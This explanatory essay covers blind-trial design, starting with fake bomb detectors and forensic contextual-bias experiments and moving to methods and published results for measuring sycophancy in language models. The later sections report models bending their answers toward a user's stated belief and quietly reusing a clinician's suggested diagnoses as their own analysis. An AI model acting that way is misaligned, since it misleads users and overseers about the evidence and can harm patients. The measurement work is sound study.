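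Nobody who knew where the sample was could be near the person searching. The sample was in one of eight boxes, so three yes-or-no signals were enough to give away its location, and a glance or a cough could supply one. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís therefore formed a hiding team and a searching team, each with one physicist and one officer. The hiding team placed the sample and left by the main entrance. It then knocked on the door of a waiting room and gave the searchers a minute to leave by another way, so the teams never met or spoke. The officers left their belongings behind, and fixed cameras filmed the whole test.

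The searcher put a marker on his chosen box without opening it, and his team left. The hiding team returned only after they had gone, then read the label inside the box and wrote it down. The searcher was not supposed to learn any of his results until all 20 trials were over, but this part of the plan failed.

### The results

Sandia tested the DKL LifeGuard in March 1998, at the request of the US Department of Energy. The manufacturer said the device could detect a living person through any material, and advertised a range of 20 metres for this model. According to Sandia Lab News' *'Human presence detector' device fails controlled tests conducted by Sandia*, the engineers set out five large plastic crates at 30-foot intervals, and a man hid in one of them. The operator, a senior DKL manager, scanned from 50 feet, within the advertised range. The investigators waited with the operator in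 a trailer while the man hid, so they did not know which crate he was in either. In 25 blind trials, the operator took much longer than in open trials and found the man 6 times. The man might have given himself away with a noise, but that could only have raised the score, so it gives no reason to doubt the failure.

Thailand's prime minister ordered a test of the GT200 in early 2010, after reports that it had missed bombs. The testers hid 20 grams of C4 explosive in one of four identical boxes. The device found it in 4 of 20 trials, while guessing would find it in 5 on average.

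| Test | Hiding places | Blind trials | Hits | Hits expected from guessing | Chance that a guesser does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKL LifeGuard, US, 1998 | 5 crates | 25 | 6 | 5 | 38% |
| GT200, Thailand, 2010 | 4 boxes | 20 | 4 | 5 | 77% |
| GT200, Mexico, 2011 | 8 boxes | 20 | 3 | 2.5 | 46% |

Human Rights Watch read too much into the Thai result when it called it worse than a roll of the dice. The score was only one hit below the average for guessing, and a guesser would score 4 or fewer in 41% of such tests. The organisation's larger complaint was about how soldiers used the readings. Lawyers told it that about 10% of suspected insurgents arrested since 2007 had been arrested because of a GT200. The government stopped buying the device after the test, but the army kept using it. Commanders cited finds in the field, which make a device look effective when nobody counts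 its misses.

Hachette Learning's *The case of the dodgy bomb detectors* confirms that British police asked Sutherland, a physicist at the University of Cambridge, to test the ADE 651. His team already knew that the box was empty, but ran field trials to rule out some unknown effect. Sutherland reports that the device did no better than chance over many trials. He calls the trials double-blind but explains only that the searcher did not know where the explosives were. The result agrees with everything else known about the device, but his 2014 article doesn't give the number of trials or hits, so readers can't tell how small an effect the trials could have detected.

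An official in Lebanon tested the ADE 651 against disabled units, a control that the other tests lacked. According to Skeptic, he hid TNT in one of five boxes and gave soldiers three devices: one complete, one without its card, and one with a disconnected cable. All twenty soldiers failed, and the disabled units did as well as the complete one. The account doesn't specify what counted as failing. If each soldier had made a single attempt, about four should have found the TNT by luck. The comparison with the disabled units is still useful because it measures what the device contributes when the same kind of person uses it.

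In 2013, a London court sentenced James McCormick, who sold the ADE 651, to ten years in prison for fraud, and Gary Bolton, who sold the GT200, to seven. The prosecutors' evidence included the Mexican results. The Intercept reported that hotels in the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh were still using the ADE 651 about two years later.

### What three hits in twenty can show

Someone guessing among eight boxes is right one time in eight, so he can expect 20/8 = 2.5 hits in 20 trials. He will rarely score exactly what he expects, and the binomial formula gives the chance of each possible score k:

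P(k) = C(20, k) × (1/8)ᵏ × (7/8)²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 trials are hits. The formula gives a 6.9% chance of no hits, 19.8% of one and 26.8% of two. These add up to 53.5%, so the guesser scores three or more in the remaining 46% of tests, and three hits are about what someone guessing with an empty box would get.

The evaluator also has to work out how often a working detector would do this badly. A detector that finds the right box half the time is equally likely to produce any of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of 20 hits and misses. One sequence has no hits, 20 have one, 190 have two and 1,140 have three, so 1,351 have three or fewer. The detector would therefore do this badly in about one test in 800. A detector that was right 80% of the time would do so less than once in a billion tests.

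Weak detectors are harder to exclude. One that found the right box a quarter of the time, twice as often as a guesser, would score three or fewer in 23% of tests. A score that low occurs in fewer than 5% of tests only if the detector's success rate is above about 34%. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís conclude that the GT200 provides no information at all about the location of the sample. The twenty trials don't quite support that on their own, but they do when combined with the lack of any working sensor. Whether the GT200 was a weak detector or no detector at all hardly mattered for the judge. The manufacturer claimed that it could detect picograms (trillionths of a gram) from as far away as five kilometres, but it missed more than 1,600 capsules in 17 of 20 trials in a single room, so its readings were no basis for searching a house.

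The physicists also had a soldier toss three coins after each search, to show how guessing would perform. The coins picked the right box only once in 20 trials, so someone could have truthfully reported that the GT200 did three times as well as chance. But a guesser gets one or none right in 27% of such tests, so the coins' score was only slightly unlucky. The calculated probability of each score under guessing is a better standard of comparison than a single set of coin tosses.

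### Choosing the number of trials

An evaluator should fix the number of trials before the test, starting from the worst performance that would still make the device worth having. Suppose a buyer would accept a detector that finds the right one of eight boxes half the time, and wants a guesser to pass less than 1% of the time. For each number of trials, the formula gives the lowest pass mark that keeps guessers out, and how often the acceptable detector would miss that mark:

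| Trials | Hits needed to pass | A guesser passes | A detector that is right half the time fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.1% | 81% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4% | 38% |
| 20 | 7 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 30 | 9 | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Five trials would be unfair to the manufacturer, because most acceptable detectors would fail. Twenty trials are probably enough. With thirty, the chance of failing an acceptable detector and the chance of passing an unacceptable one are both below 1%.

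Mochán and Ramírez-Solís chose 20 trials to suit a better detector, one that is right 85% of the time. The chance that such a detector would fail more than half the trials is below 1 in 10,000, and so is the chance that a guesser would succeed in more than half. A pass mark of 11 hits would be too harsh on a detector that is right half the time, which would fall short in 59% of tests. The pass mark therefore has to be based on the accuracy that the seller claims or the buyer needs.

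More boxes also help, since they make lucky hits rarer. With two boxes, a guesser is right half the time, so the pass mark for 20 trials is 16, compared with seven for eight boxes. A detector that is right 80% of the time would fail 37% of tests with two boxes but almost never fail with eight.

### What went wrong in the Mexican test

After five blind trials, the first operator said he was exhausted and asked to extend the test over several days. The judge's order required the physicists to finish in one day, so they let the officers swap roles after every fifth trial. The officer who had been hiding the sample, and had watched the GT200 miss it repeatedly, became the searcher, and from then on both operators knew how badly the test was going.

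This did not affect the score, because new coin tosses chose the box for each trial and the sample's earlier locations gave the searcher no clue to its current one. It did give the officers a motive to object, and time to do it. The new searcher said that marijuana vapour from an envelope might have contaminated the boxes. It turned out that he had put a marijuana card into his GT200 alongside the other cards because he believed it made the device stronger. He also said that climbing the stairs from the waiting room had left him agitated. The other officer pointed out that the manual recommended working with a trained dog or a colleague who would search by hand.

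Operators elsewhere explained failures in similar ways. The DKL manager said that the sharp edges of the crates distorted the field, although his company advertised that the device could penetrate any camouflage. According to a US embassy cable from Thailand, quoted in the blog post *R v McCormick*, defenders of the GT200 blamed tired or sick operators. Some of these explanations might have been reasonable for a real instrument, but the devices' defenders offered them only after misses. Nobody suggested discounting a hit because the operator had been tired.

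One of the Mexican complaints came from an officer who thought that the GT200 often picked a box next to the right one, and said that it was only supposed to indicate the general area. The physicists rejected this because the manual gave an uncertainty of two metres and the boxes stood at least six metres apart. If they had accepted it and counted neighbouring boxes as hits, someone guessing among eight boxes in a row would have been right 34% of the time, and the number of hits expected from guessing would have risen from 2.5 to about seven. A score of three would still have been poor, but six or seven might have looked impressive to anyone still comparing it with 2.5.

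A few changes would have left less room for excuses. Before each trial, the operator could have signed a statement that he was rested and the device was working, with the right to postpone the trial but not to cancel it afterwards. The physicists could have spread the open trials, in which the operator knew where the sample was, through the day. If he found the sample in an open trial at five o'clock but missed it in a blind trial ten minutes later, tiredness would be a poor explanation. With a third officer in reserve, nobody who had seen the results would have needed to search.

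The test almost didn't happen. The army had earlier turned down an offer from a former president of the Academy to supervise a scientific trial, saying that its contract with the seller did not allow one. A contract for a decision aid should give the buyer the right to test it.

### From detectors to software

Software buyers can use the same basic design without seeing inside the product, so a hospital can test a model whose manufacturer keeps its workings secret. DKL did not let Sandia take its detector apart, and confidentiality agreements kept the Thai testers from opening theirs, but neither restriction affected the count of hits.

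The tests also included the operator. A GT200 with nobody holding it would have pointed nowhere and shown nothing about how it worked at a checkpoint. Similarly, a doctor who consults a chatbot chooses which symptoms to mention, words the question and decides whether to ask again, so a test that uses tidy questions written by the developers can miss everything the doctor contributes. The evaluator should have real users put real cases to the chatbot, and neither the users nor the person who hands over the files should know how those cases turned out. The outcomes should also be absent from the model's training data. If a case and its diagnosis have appeared in a journal, both may be in that data, and the trial is then not blind even if nobody taking part knows the diagnosis.

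Unlike the detector, which the user's hand moves, an AI model receives the user's view as data that the evaluator can save, remove or rewrite. The Mexican physicists could not remove or rewrite what an officer knew, because an officer who has seen the sample go into a box cannot forget it for the next trial.

Independent trials are harder to count with software. In the ballroom test, a coin toss made each search a new problem, so 20 searches gave 20 separate pieces of evidence. A model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same case, so the number of independent trials is closer to the number of different cases than to the number of runs.

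A good score is also weaker evidence for an AI decision aid than it would have been for the GT200 in the ballroom. If the GT200 had found the right box 15 times out of 20, the operator's own judgement could not have explained it, because he had no information about which box was right. A doctor who does not know the diagnosis has still read the patient's history. She may often be right on her own, and a chatbot that only agrees with her will be right just as often. She still has an opinion when she is blinded to the diagnosis, so the evaluator has to record that opinion or vary it.

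## Showing forensic experts the same evidence in a different context

Like the doctor with a chatbot, fingerprint examiners have real skill, so an evaluator can't simply compare their scores with guessing. In 2006, psychologists published experiments that compared each examiner's decisions with his own earlier ones. They showed him prints he had already judged, told him a different story about the case, and counted how often he reversed his decision. The prints were the same both times, so a reversal had to come from the story, ordinary inconsistency, or a change in the examiner over the years.

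A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, often smudged or incomplete, with a clean print taken from a suspect. He can conclude that the same finger left both (a match, or identification), that different fingers did (an exclusion), or that there is too little detail to decide. A confession matters to the detective but has no bearing on whether the ridges correspond. Examiners often receive this kind of information anyway. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that more than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record. In these experiments, the examiner stands in for the decision aid and the detective for its user. The detective's prior view can reach the examiner along with the case details.

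### Five matches and a false story

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had agreed in writing to be tested at some point in the next 12 months, without knowing when. The researchers needed experts whose old decisions they could retrieve in secret and who were unfamiliar with the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI had wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

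For each expert, the researchers found a different pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real investigation in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study or the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then asked each expert to examine the pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts could use their usual equipment and take unlimited time, and they were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

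One expert called the prints a match again. Three now declared a definite non-match, and the fourth found too little information to decide.

The Madrid story was unusually strong because it gave the experts the answer, whereas an alibi only makes a match less likely. An expert who believed the colleague and only wanted to be right should have said that the prints didn't match, but the instructions asked for a judgement of the prints alone. A detective who received one of the three exclusions would have taken it for new evidence, although it only repeated the story.

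Five people is also a small sample. Dror and colleagues reply that even if they had tested 50 experts and none of the other 45 had changed their minds, about 10% would still have been susceptible (the exact figure is 8%, or four out of 50). This assumes that the story caused all four changes. The experts did not re-examine any pairs without a story, so we can't tell from the experiment how many decisions they would have changed anyway. And because all five earlier decisions were matches, any change due to ordinary inconsistency would also have been in the direction the story suggested.

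### How often examiners change their minds without a story

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) was a larger study of how often examiners change their decisions when the context has not changed. In it, 72 examiners each judged 25 pairs of prints that they had already judged about seven months earlier. The researchers didn't tell them the pairs were repeats and gave them no case information. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and were less consistent on pairs they rated as difficult. Most changed decisions became "inconclusive".

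If each of the five experts in the Madrid experiment had an 11% chance of abandoning a match, four or more would do so in only about one in 1,550 such experiments. If difficult pairs raised that chance to 30%, it would still happen only 3% of the time. Three of the four who abandoned the match also switched to the opposite conclusion instead of to "inconclusive". The comparison is rough, because five years is much longer than seven months, but ordinary inconsistency probably doesn't explain the whole result.

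*An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (Charlton, 2011) describes in detail a follow-up experiment in which Dror and Charlton repeated some comparisons unchanged. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four they had called matches and four they had excluded. Half of each kind were relatively difficult. Four pairs came with no added context, and the other four came with an everyday detail that contradicted the expert's earlier decision. Experts were told that the suspect had confessed if they had excluded the print, or that the suspect had been in police custody at the time of the crime if they had called it a match.

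The experts changed six of the 48 decisions:

| Earlier decision | Changed with a contradictory story | Changed with no story |
|---|---|---|
| Match, difficult pair | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Match, easier pair | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Exclusion, difficult pair | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Exclusion, easier pair | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All | 4 of 24 (17%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |

The experts changed their minds in four of 24 decisions (17%) when given a story and two of 24 (8%) without one, but these numbers are too small to show that the story was responsible. If the six changes had fallen at random among the 48 decisions, four or more would have been in decisions with a story a third of the time. One expert also made three of the six changes. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites the 17% without the 8%, which makes the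 evidence look stronger than it is.

In 12 trials, a confession never turned an exclusion into a match, which is also at odds with the usual worry about confessions. All four changes in the table's column with stories came after an alibi, and they would have helped the suspect. Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to exclude a print than to declare a match, which makes sense because one clear discrepancy is enough for an exclusion. A story might therefore change a match to an exclusion more easily than the reverse, but 12 trials of each kind are too few to establish that.

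Charlton also warns that the pairs without a story were not free of context. The experts had made their original decisions during live investigations, with whatever they knew about those cases, and had gained years of experience since. The head of the laboratory had also told them that the project was about problematic prints, which could have made them doubt any pair in the folder.

Inconsistency between experts causes a similar problem when the evaluator compares different people. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used the DNA evidence from a gang rape in the US state of Georgia. The sample was a mixture of DNA from more than one person, which can be hard to interpret. One of the attackers had testified against other men in return for a lighter sentence. The law required corroboration before a court could use his testimony, so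 the prosecution depended on the DNA. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of the men he had named.

The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts at a government laboratory in North America but left out the story. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts. But analysts weren't randomly assigned to hear the story, so the original analysts may also have differed from the 17 in training or in their laboratory's rules. The 17 also disagreed with each other, despite sharing a laboratory, guidelines and information, so some of the gap between them and the original analysts could be ordinary disagreement. Telling the story to a random half of the 17 would have separated its effect from these other explanations. Dror and Hampikian write only that the context appears to have influenced the interpretation.

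### Rankings and scores from a computer

A computer supplies part of the context in much fingerprint work. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) searches a database for prints that resemble a crime-scene mark and lists the candidates from most to least similar. A human examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 examiners thousands of these lists as part of their normal casework. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had moved to the top, near the top, near the bottom or to the bottom.

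The matching print's position in the list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. They were more likely to wrongly declare a match with a print near the top, and did so even when the true match was further down. The similarity scores had no detectable effect.

Outside the experiment, examiners can reasonably pay attention to the order, since AFIS usually puts the true match first if it finds one. But they are supposed to check the computer's ranking, and automation bias makes that check weaker than it appears. The experiment is the easiest of the forensic designs to copy for a decision aid, because the evaluator only has to rearrange the output. If a chatbot suggests five possible diagnoses, for example, the evaluator can shuffle them before the doctor sees them and check whether she favours whichever comes first.

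Police also use face-recognition software that produces lists of candidates. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a picture of a robber with three faces that a program had supposedly found. All three people were presumably innocent, so anyone who chose a face made a mistake. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned a biography to each face: one man had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when the robbery took place, and the third had served in the military. Of the 84 participants who chose a face, 51% picked the man with similar convictions, 26% the man who had been in prison, and 23% the man who had served in the military.

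Random assignment serves the same purpose here as repeating the evidence unchanged. Every face was equally likely to get each biography, so inconsistent judgments would spread the choices evenly across the biographies and could not favour the man with the convictions. The surprisingly high figure for the man in prison may mean that participants noticed the word "prison" but missed that he had an alibi. Most of them did badly on an attention check at the end.

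In the other task, the three faces came with similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the 98 as most like the robber but chose the three faces almost equally often (35%, 32% and 34%). Stewart and Kukucka attribute the higher ratings to the score. But the face with the 98 always came first, so its position could have raised the ratings, just as position influenced the fingerprint examiners. The tasks also differed in the race of the men pictured, so the experiment can't show that biographies influence people more than numbers do.

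### Caution, errors and null results

Context can change an expert's answer without making it wrong. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) asked 43 fingerprint experts to judge the same six comparisons. Fifteen received no context. Twelve saw conclusions supposedly from a trained examiner, and 16 saw an official report and conclusions they believed came from an internationally known expert in a real case. The context made experts more reluctant to declare a match but did not lead them into errors. The experts made 4 errors, compared with 46 by 86 medical students doing the same task.

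This is good evidence against the idea that experts simply adopt whatever a respected colleague has concluded. But an expert who retreats to "inconclusive" after reading a colleague's worksheet has still been influenced by it, and the detective loses whatever the prints could have added. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found a similar asymmetry when examiners judged whether a mark was clear enough to use. Examiners who knew that a colleague had called the mark unsuitable were more likely to call it unsuitable themselves, but knowing that a colleague had called it suitable made no difference.

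Other experiments found no effect. *A biased opinion* (Stevenage and Bennett, 2017) describes a study by Hall and Player in which 70 experts compared prints from either a forgery or a murder. The experts felt that the type of crime had affected them, but their decisions were the same in both groups. Critics objected that some experts might not have noticed the type of crime, might have talked to each other, or might have answered more carefully because they knew they were in a test. The manipulation was also weak because a murder may upset an examiner but, unlike an alibi, gives no hint about whether this suspect's print should match.

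More recently, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, varied how much case information fingerprint experts and students received before comparing prints and shoe marks. Withholding the information, or removing only the irrelevant parts, had no effect on the participants' judgements. By contrast, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, cite a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines showing an influence of confirmation bias. That count shows that the effect is not limited to fingerprints, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in everyday work. OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, concluded in *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025) that researchers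 still need to establish how contextual information affects fingerprint examiners' decisions.

A story that strongly implies an answer can reverse an experienced examiner's decision, and the order of a computer's list can affect which errors examiners make. But nobody has shown that ordinary case details reverse a large share of routine decisions.

### When following the context improves accuracy

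Some forensic practitioners argue that context can make examiners more accurate. They have a point, because suspects who confess are usually guilty, and an examiner who leans towards a match after a confession will often be right. In an experiment by Stevenage and Bennett, students compared fingerprints after learning the result of a DNA test in the same case. A correct DNA result raised their accuracy when they were struggling with the prints.

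Stewart and Kukucka reply that a judgement based on irrelevant information is worthless even when it is correct, because it does not come from the examiner's expertise and a court may count the same evidence twice. "Worthless" is too strong when the examiner gives the context only a little weight, but they are right about double counting. Suppose a DNA result makes a detective 90% sure of a suspect's guilt. The prints are difficult, and an examiner who sees only the prints is right 70% of the time. If he reports a match, the detective can raise her estimate to 95%, and if he reports an exclusion, she should lower it to 79%. If he instead sees the DNA result and repeats it, he is right 90% of the time, but the detective should still be 90% sure after hearing his report.

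An evaluator who checked only the examiner's accuracy would recommend showing him the DNA result. Counting how often he reversed his conclusion about the same evidence would reveal the problem, because his answer would change whenever the DNA result did.

### Using the design to test a decision aid

The same design can test a radiologist who reads scans with the help of software. The evaluator takes scans the radiologist has already assessed with the software and puts them back in the queue, some with a different suspected diagnosis in the referral note and, as a necessary comparison, some with the original note. Both groups need the same delay between readings, since the radiologist's standards may drift and the manufacturer may update the software. The evaluator can then estimate the effect of the note by subtracting the reversal rate for scans with original notes from the rate for scans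 with changed notes.

The evaluator will need many more cases than Dror and Charlton, who had 24 judgements with altered context and 24 without. A study needs about 250 independent judgements with the altered note and 250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 8% to 17% at the usual 5% significance level. It also helps to record the direction of each change, because inconsistency should produce some changes towards the suggested diagnosis and some away from it. The evaluator should include scans on which the radiologist originally reached different conclusions, so that changes in both directions are possible.

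Hard cases are the most useful, because the evidence leaves more room for something else to decide the answer. Stevenage and Bennett made a task harder without altering the prints by giving some of their 48 students only two seconds to study each pair, while others had as long as they liked. The DNA result influenced the students more under time pressure. The evidence from faces is less clear. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short security videos, then told them whether someone with exceptional face-recognition skills thought a photograph showed the same person. The verdicts were invented, and half were wrong. Participants got about 5.0 out of six answers right when the verdict was correct and 4.5 when it was wrong. The gap was wider with blurred videos than with clear ones, but not by enough to rule out chance.

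Experts are also less consistent on difficult cases when the context stays the same. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, the experts changed three of 12 decisions on difficult pairs with a story and two of 12 without one. An evaluator who selects hard cases therefore needs to repeat equally hard cases without changing the context. The evaluator should also report results for hard and easy cases separately, since an average over mostly hard cases would overstate the effect in routine work.

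The people being tested should not know which cases are tests, because someone who suspects a trick may ignore a referral note that would normally sway her. The largest effect on fingerprint experts came from the Madrid experiment, in which they thought they were doing a favour for a colleague. But that experiment also gave them the most suggestive background story, so secrecy may not explain the difference. Radiologists could give the same kind of consent as those experts, agreeing in advance to unannounced test cases over the coming year. Someone would then have to intercept their reports on the test cases before they reached a patient's file.

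To keep the test secret, the radiologist must also not recognise the scan, which is why the forensic researchers waited months or years. An evaluator can rerun a language model on the same case within seconds if the model starts each conversation afresh.

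## Changing the user's stated view and the evidence separately

The forensic experiments varied the story that accompanied a fingerprint and kept the print the same, so they measured how far the story could move an examiner's answer, but not how far a different print would have moved it. With a language model, an evaluator can measure both effects by changing the user's stated view and the evidence separately. Both are needed to judge an aid. If the user's opinion moves its answer by 10 points, the fault is small when the evidence moves the answer by 80 points, but disqualifying when the evidence moves it by only five.

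### The two-by-two design

The evaluator writes two versions of a case, one with evidence for the outcome and one with evidence against it. For a patient who may have sepsis, the blood pressure and lactate could be clearly abnormal in one version and normal in the other. The evaluator then adds a sentence in which the user leans yes ("I think this is sepsis") or no ("I don't think this is sepsis"). That gives four combinations, and the evaluator runs each many times in fresh conversations. Two more sets of runs leave the user's view out. An invented aid might answer yes in these shares of runs:

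| | User leans yes | User leans no | No user view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for sepsis | 95% | 60% | 85% |
| Evidence against sepsis | 70% | 20% | 30% |

Changing the evidence from negative to positive raises the answer by 25 points when the user leans yes (from 70 to 95) and by 40 when she leans no (from 20 to 60), an average of 32.5. Changing the user's view from no to yes raises it by 35 points when the evidence is positive (from 60 to 95) and by 50 when it is negative (from 20 to 70), an average of 42.5. The user's view therefore affects the answer more than the evidence does.

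The 10-point gap between the two averages comes entirely from cases where the user and the evidence conflict. The aid answers yes in 70% of runs when only the user favours sepsis, and in 60% when only the evidence does. An evaluator who can do only a few runs should use them on these two combinations.

In the runs without a user view, the evidence moves the aid's answer by 55 points, so stating any view makes the aid less responsive to the patient. Compared with those runs, a user whose view fits the evidence moves the answer by only 10 points, but one who is wrong moves it by 25 or 40.

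If a user leans yes, the aid is only 1.4 times as likely to answer yes when the evidence supports sepsis as when it doesn't (95% of runs compared with 70%). Without her view in the prompt, the ratio would have been 2.8. A no is much more informative to her, because the aid is six times as likely to answer no when the evidence is against sepsis as when it supports it (30% compared with 5%). An aid that leans towards its user's view can therefore still inform her when it disagrees.

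Both averages depend on how strongly the evaluator worded the views and how far apart the two sets of results are. A lactate value that moves from slightly high to slightly low should affect the aid's answer less than almost any doctor's opinion does. The two versions should differ enough that doctors who read them with no opinion attached would mostly give opposite answers. One of those doctors should also check that each version is medically consistent, since a normal lactate makes little sense in a file that describes a patient in shock.

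Most published experiments fill in only one row of this table, because they vary the user's stated view but hold the evidence fixed. This can reveal sycophancy but can't show whether it outweighs the evidence. Runs with no stated user view are more common. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to define sycophancy in *THESIS-MoE*, where agreement is sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently without the stated belief.

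### Scores for sycophancy

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, reduce the comparison between opposite users to one number:

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | nudged towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudged away from yes) + τ)]

P is the share of prompts to which the model answers yes, and τ is one millionth, added to prevent division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge makes no difference, 0.3 means the model answers yes twice as often when nudged towards yes as when nudged away from it, and 1 means it does so ten times as often. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, the aid in the table answers yes in 82.5% of runs when the user leans yes and in 40% when she leans no, so its score is 0.31.

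The researchers took 500 prompts from each of three collections that have no agreed right answers, and added nudges such as "It's probably A" or "It's probably not A". They varied the user's certainty (maybe, probably, certainly) and the grammar of the nudge, and restricted six models to one-word answers. These were the highest and lowest average scores:

| Task | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
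| Judging who was in the wrong in a personal conflict | Mistral Large 3: 0.52 (3.3 times as often) | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.13 (1.3 times) |
| Choosing the better of two answers | Mistral Large 3: 1.35 (22 times) | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.25 (1.8 times) |
| Contested debate questions | Gemma 3 4B: 0.66 (4.6 times) | Claude Haiku 4.5: −0.06 (0.9 times) |

More certain wording generally raised the scores, and commands had the most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout compared two answers, its score rose from 0.28 for a tentative "consider that maybe it's A" to 1.83 for the version with "certainly". Questions such as "Isn't it certainly A?" barely changed the score.

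The formula has two weaknesses. First, a single reply can change a model's average a good deal. Mistral scored 5.97 for one kind of nudge, which by the paper's definition is possible only if the model never chose answer A when nudged away from it. One A among the 500 replies would have brought that score below 2.8. Second, the score depends on which answer the evaluator counts. The aid in the first table scores 0.31 for yes answers but 0.54 for no answers from the same runs. A measure based on odds would give the same result either way.

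Bhalla and Gligorić then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. The instruction helped some models a little, but Llama agreed with its users more than before, and Claude Haiku became more likely to contradict them. A longer prompt with ten worked examples did better. In each example, the model considered what it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite, and then what it would say if it ignored the user. At the middle level of certainty, Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Haiku overcorrected again, to −0.37 at the highest level. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet real evidence along with this prompt, its answers still followed the evidence, but they didn't test this on any other model.

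A warning against sycophancy can also replace wrong answers with evasive ones. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real searches, and allowed "uncertain" as a reply. When the user stated a wrong belief, adding an instruction to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points. It did not improve the accuracy of DeepSeek or Doubao, and some correct answers became uncertain. An evaluator who measured only agreement with the user would have counted those uncertain answers as successes.

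Few people ask for one-word answers, and a model can favour its user's view through its choice of words. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, therefore had two language models read each exchange and estimate how probable the user seemed to think a claim was, and how probable the reply made it sound. The score is the slope of the second estimate on the first, in log-odds, multiplied by 100. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. If a user goes from undecided to 90% sure, the probability conveyed by the reply rises from 50% to 65% for a model with a score of 28, and from 50% to 82% for a model with a score of 70.

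The researchers tested 18 models on 349 claims. They separated prompts in which the user wanted an answer from prompts in which she assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a notice that contains an exaggerated health statistic. The results for some of the flagship models of August 2026 were:

| Model | Answering a question | Carrying out a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
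| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models scored higher on tasks than on questions, even though the researchers kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered. A hospital that tests a model with questions but uses it to draft discharge letters may therefore badly underestimate the problem. The order of the models is more reliable than the exact figures, because one of the two judging models, used alone, produced task scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other did.

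### Doctors' suggestions and content steering

A doctor often gives a model more than a yes or a no, and may share a list of possible diagnoses and the tests she plans to order. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied what models do with such a list. They took 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2024 and January 2026 and removed the doctors' reasoning from each. They then tested eight models at different levels of reasoning, for a total of 21 settings.

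Each model received the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or with a misleading list. The researchers instructed it to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. They ran every combination 20 times, which gave 3,660 answers for each setting.

The model's list shared three or more diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs without access to the expert's list and in 93.5% of runs with it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The runs without the list are needed for comparison because a good model and a good doctor will list many of the same diseases independently. Only the increase counts as content steering, the paper's term for a model's reuse of a clinician's suggestions beyond what it would have produced alone. With lists that 28 real clinicians had written for six other cases, the effect on GPT-4o was larger, from 8.3% to 79.4%.

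Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary sycophancy because the user can't see it happen. A doctor who suggests lupus can discount the reply "You're right, it's probably lupus", but if the model lists lupus third in what it presents as its own analysis, she can't tell that it came from her.

The expert's list raised accuracy in all 21 settings, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The researchers counted a run as accurate if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's answer. But the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied the list would have scored close to 100%. The researchers say they can't separate better reasoning from copying. In either case, a diagnosis already on the list is not new to the expert who wrote the list.

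In the misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 settings and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

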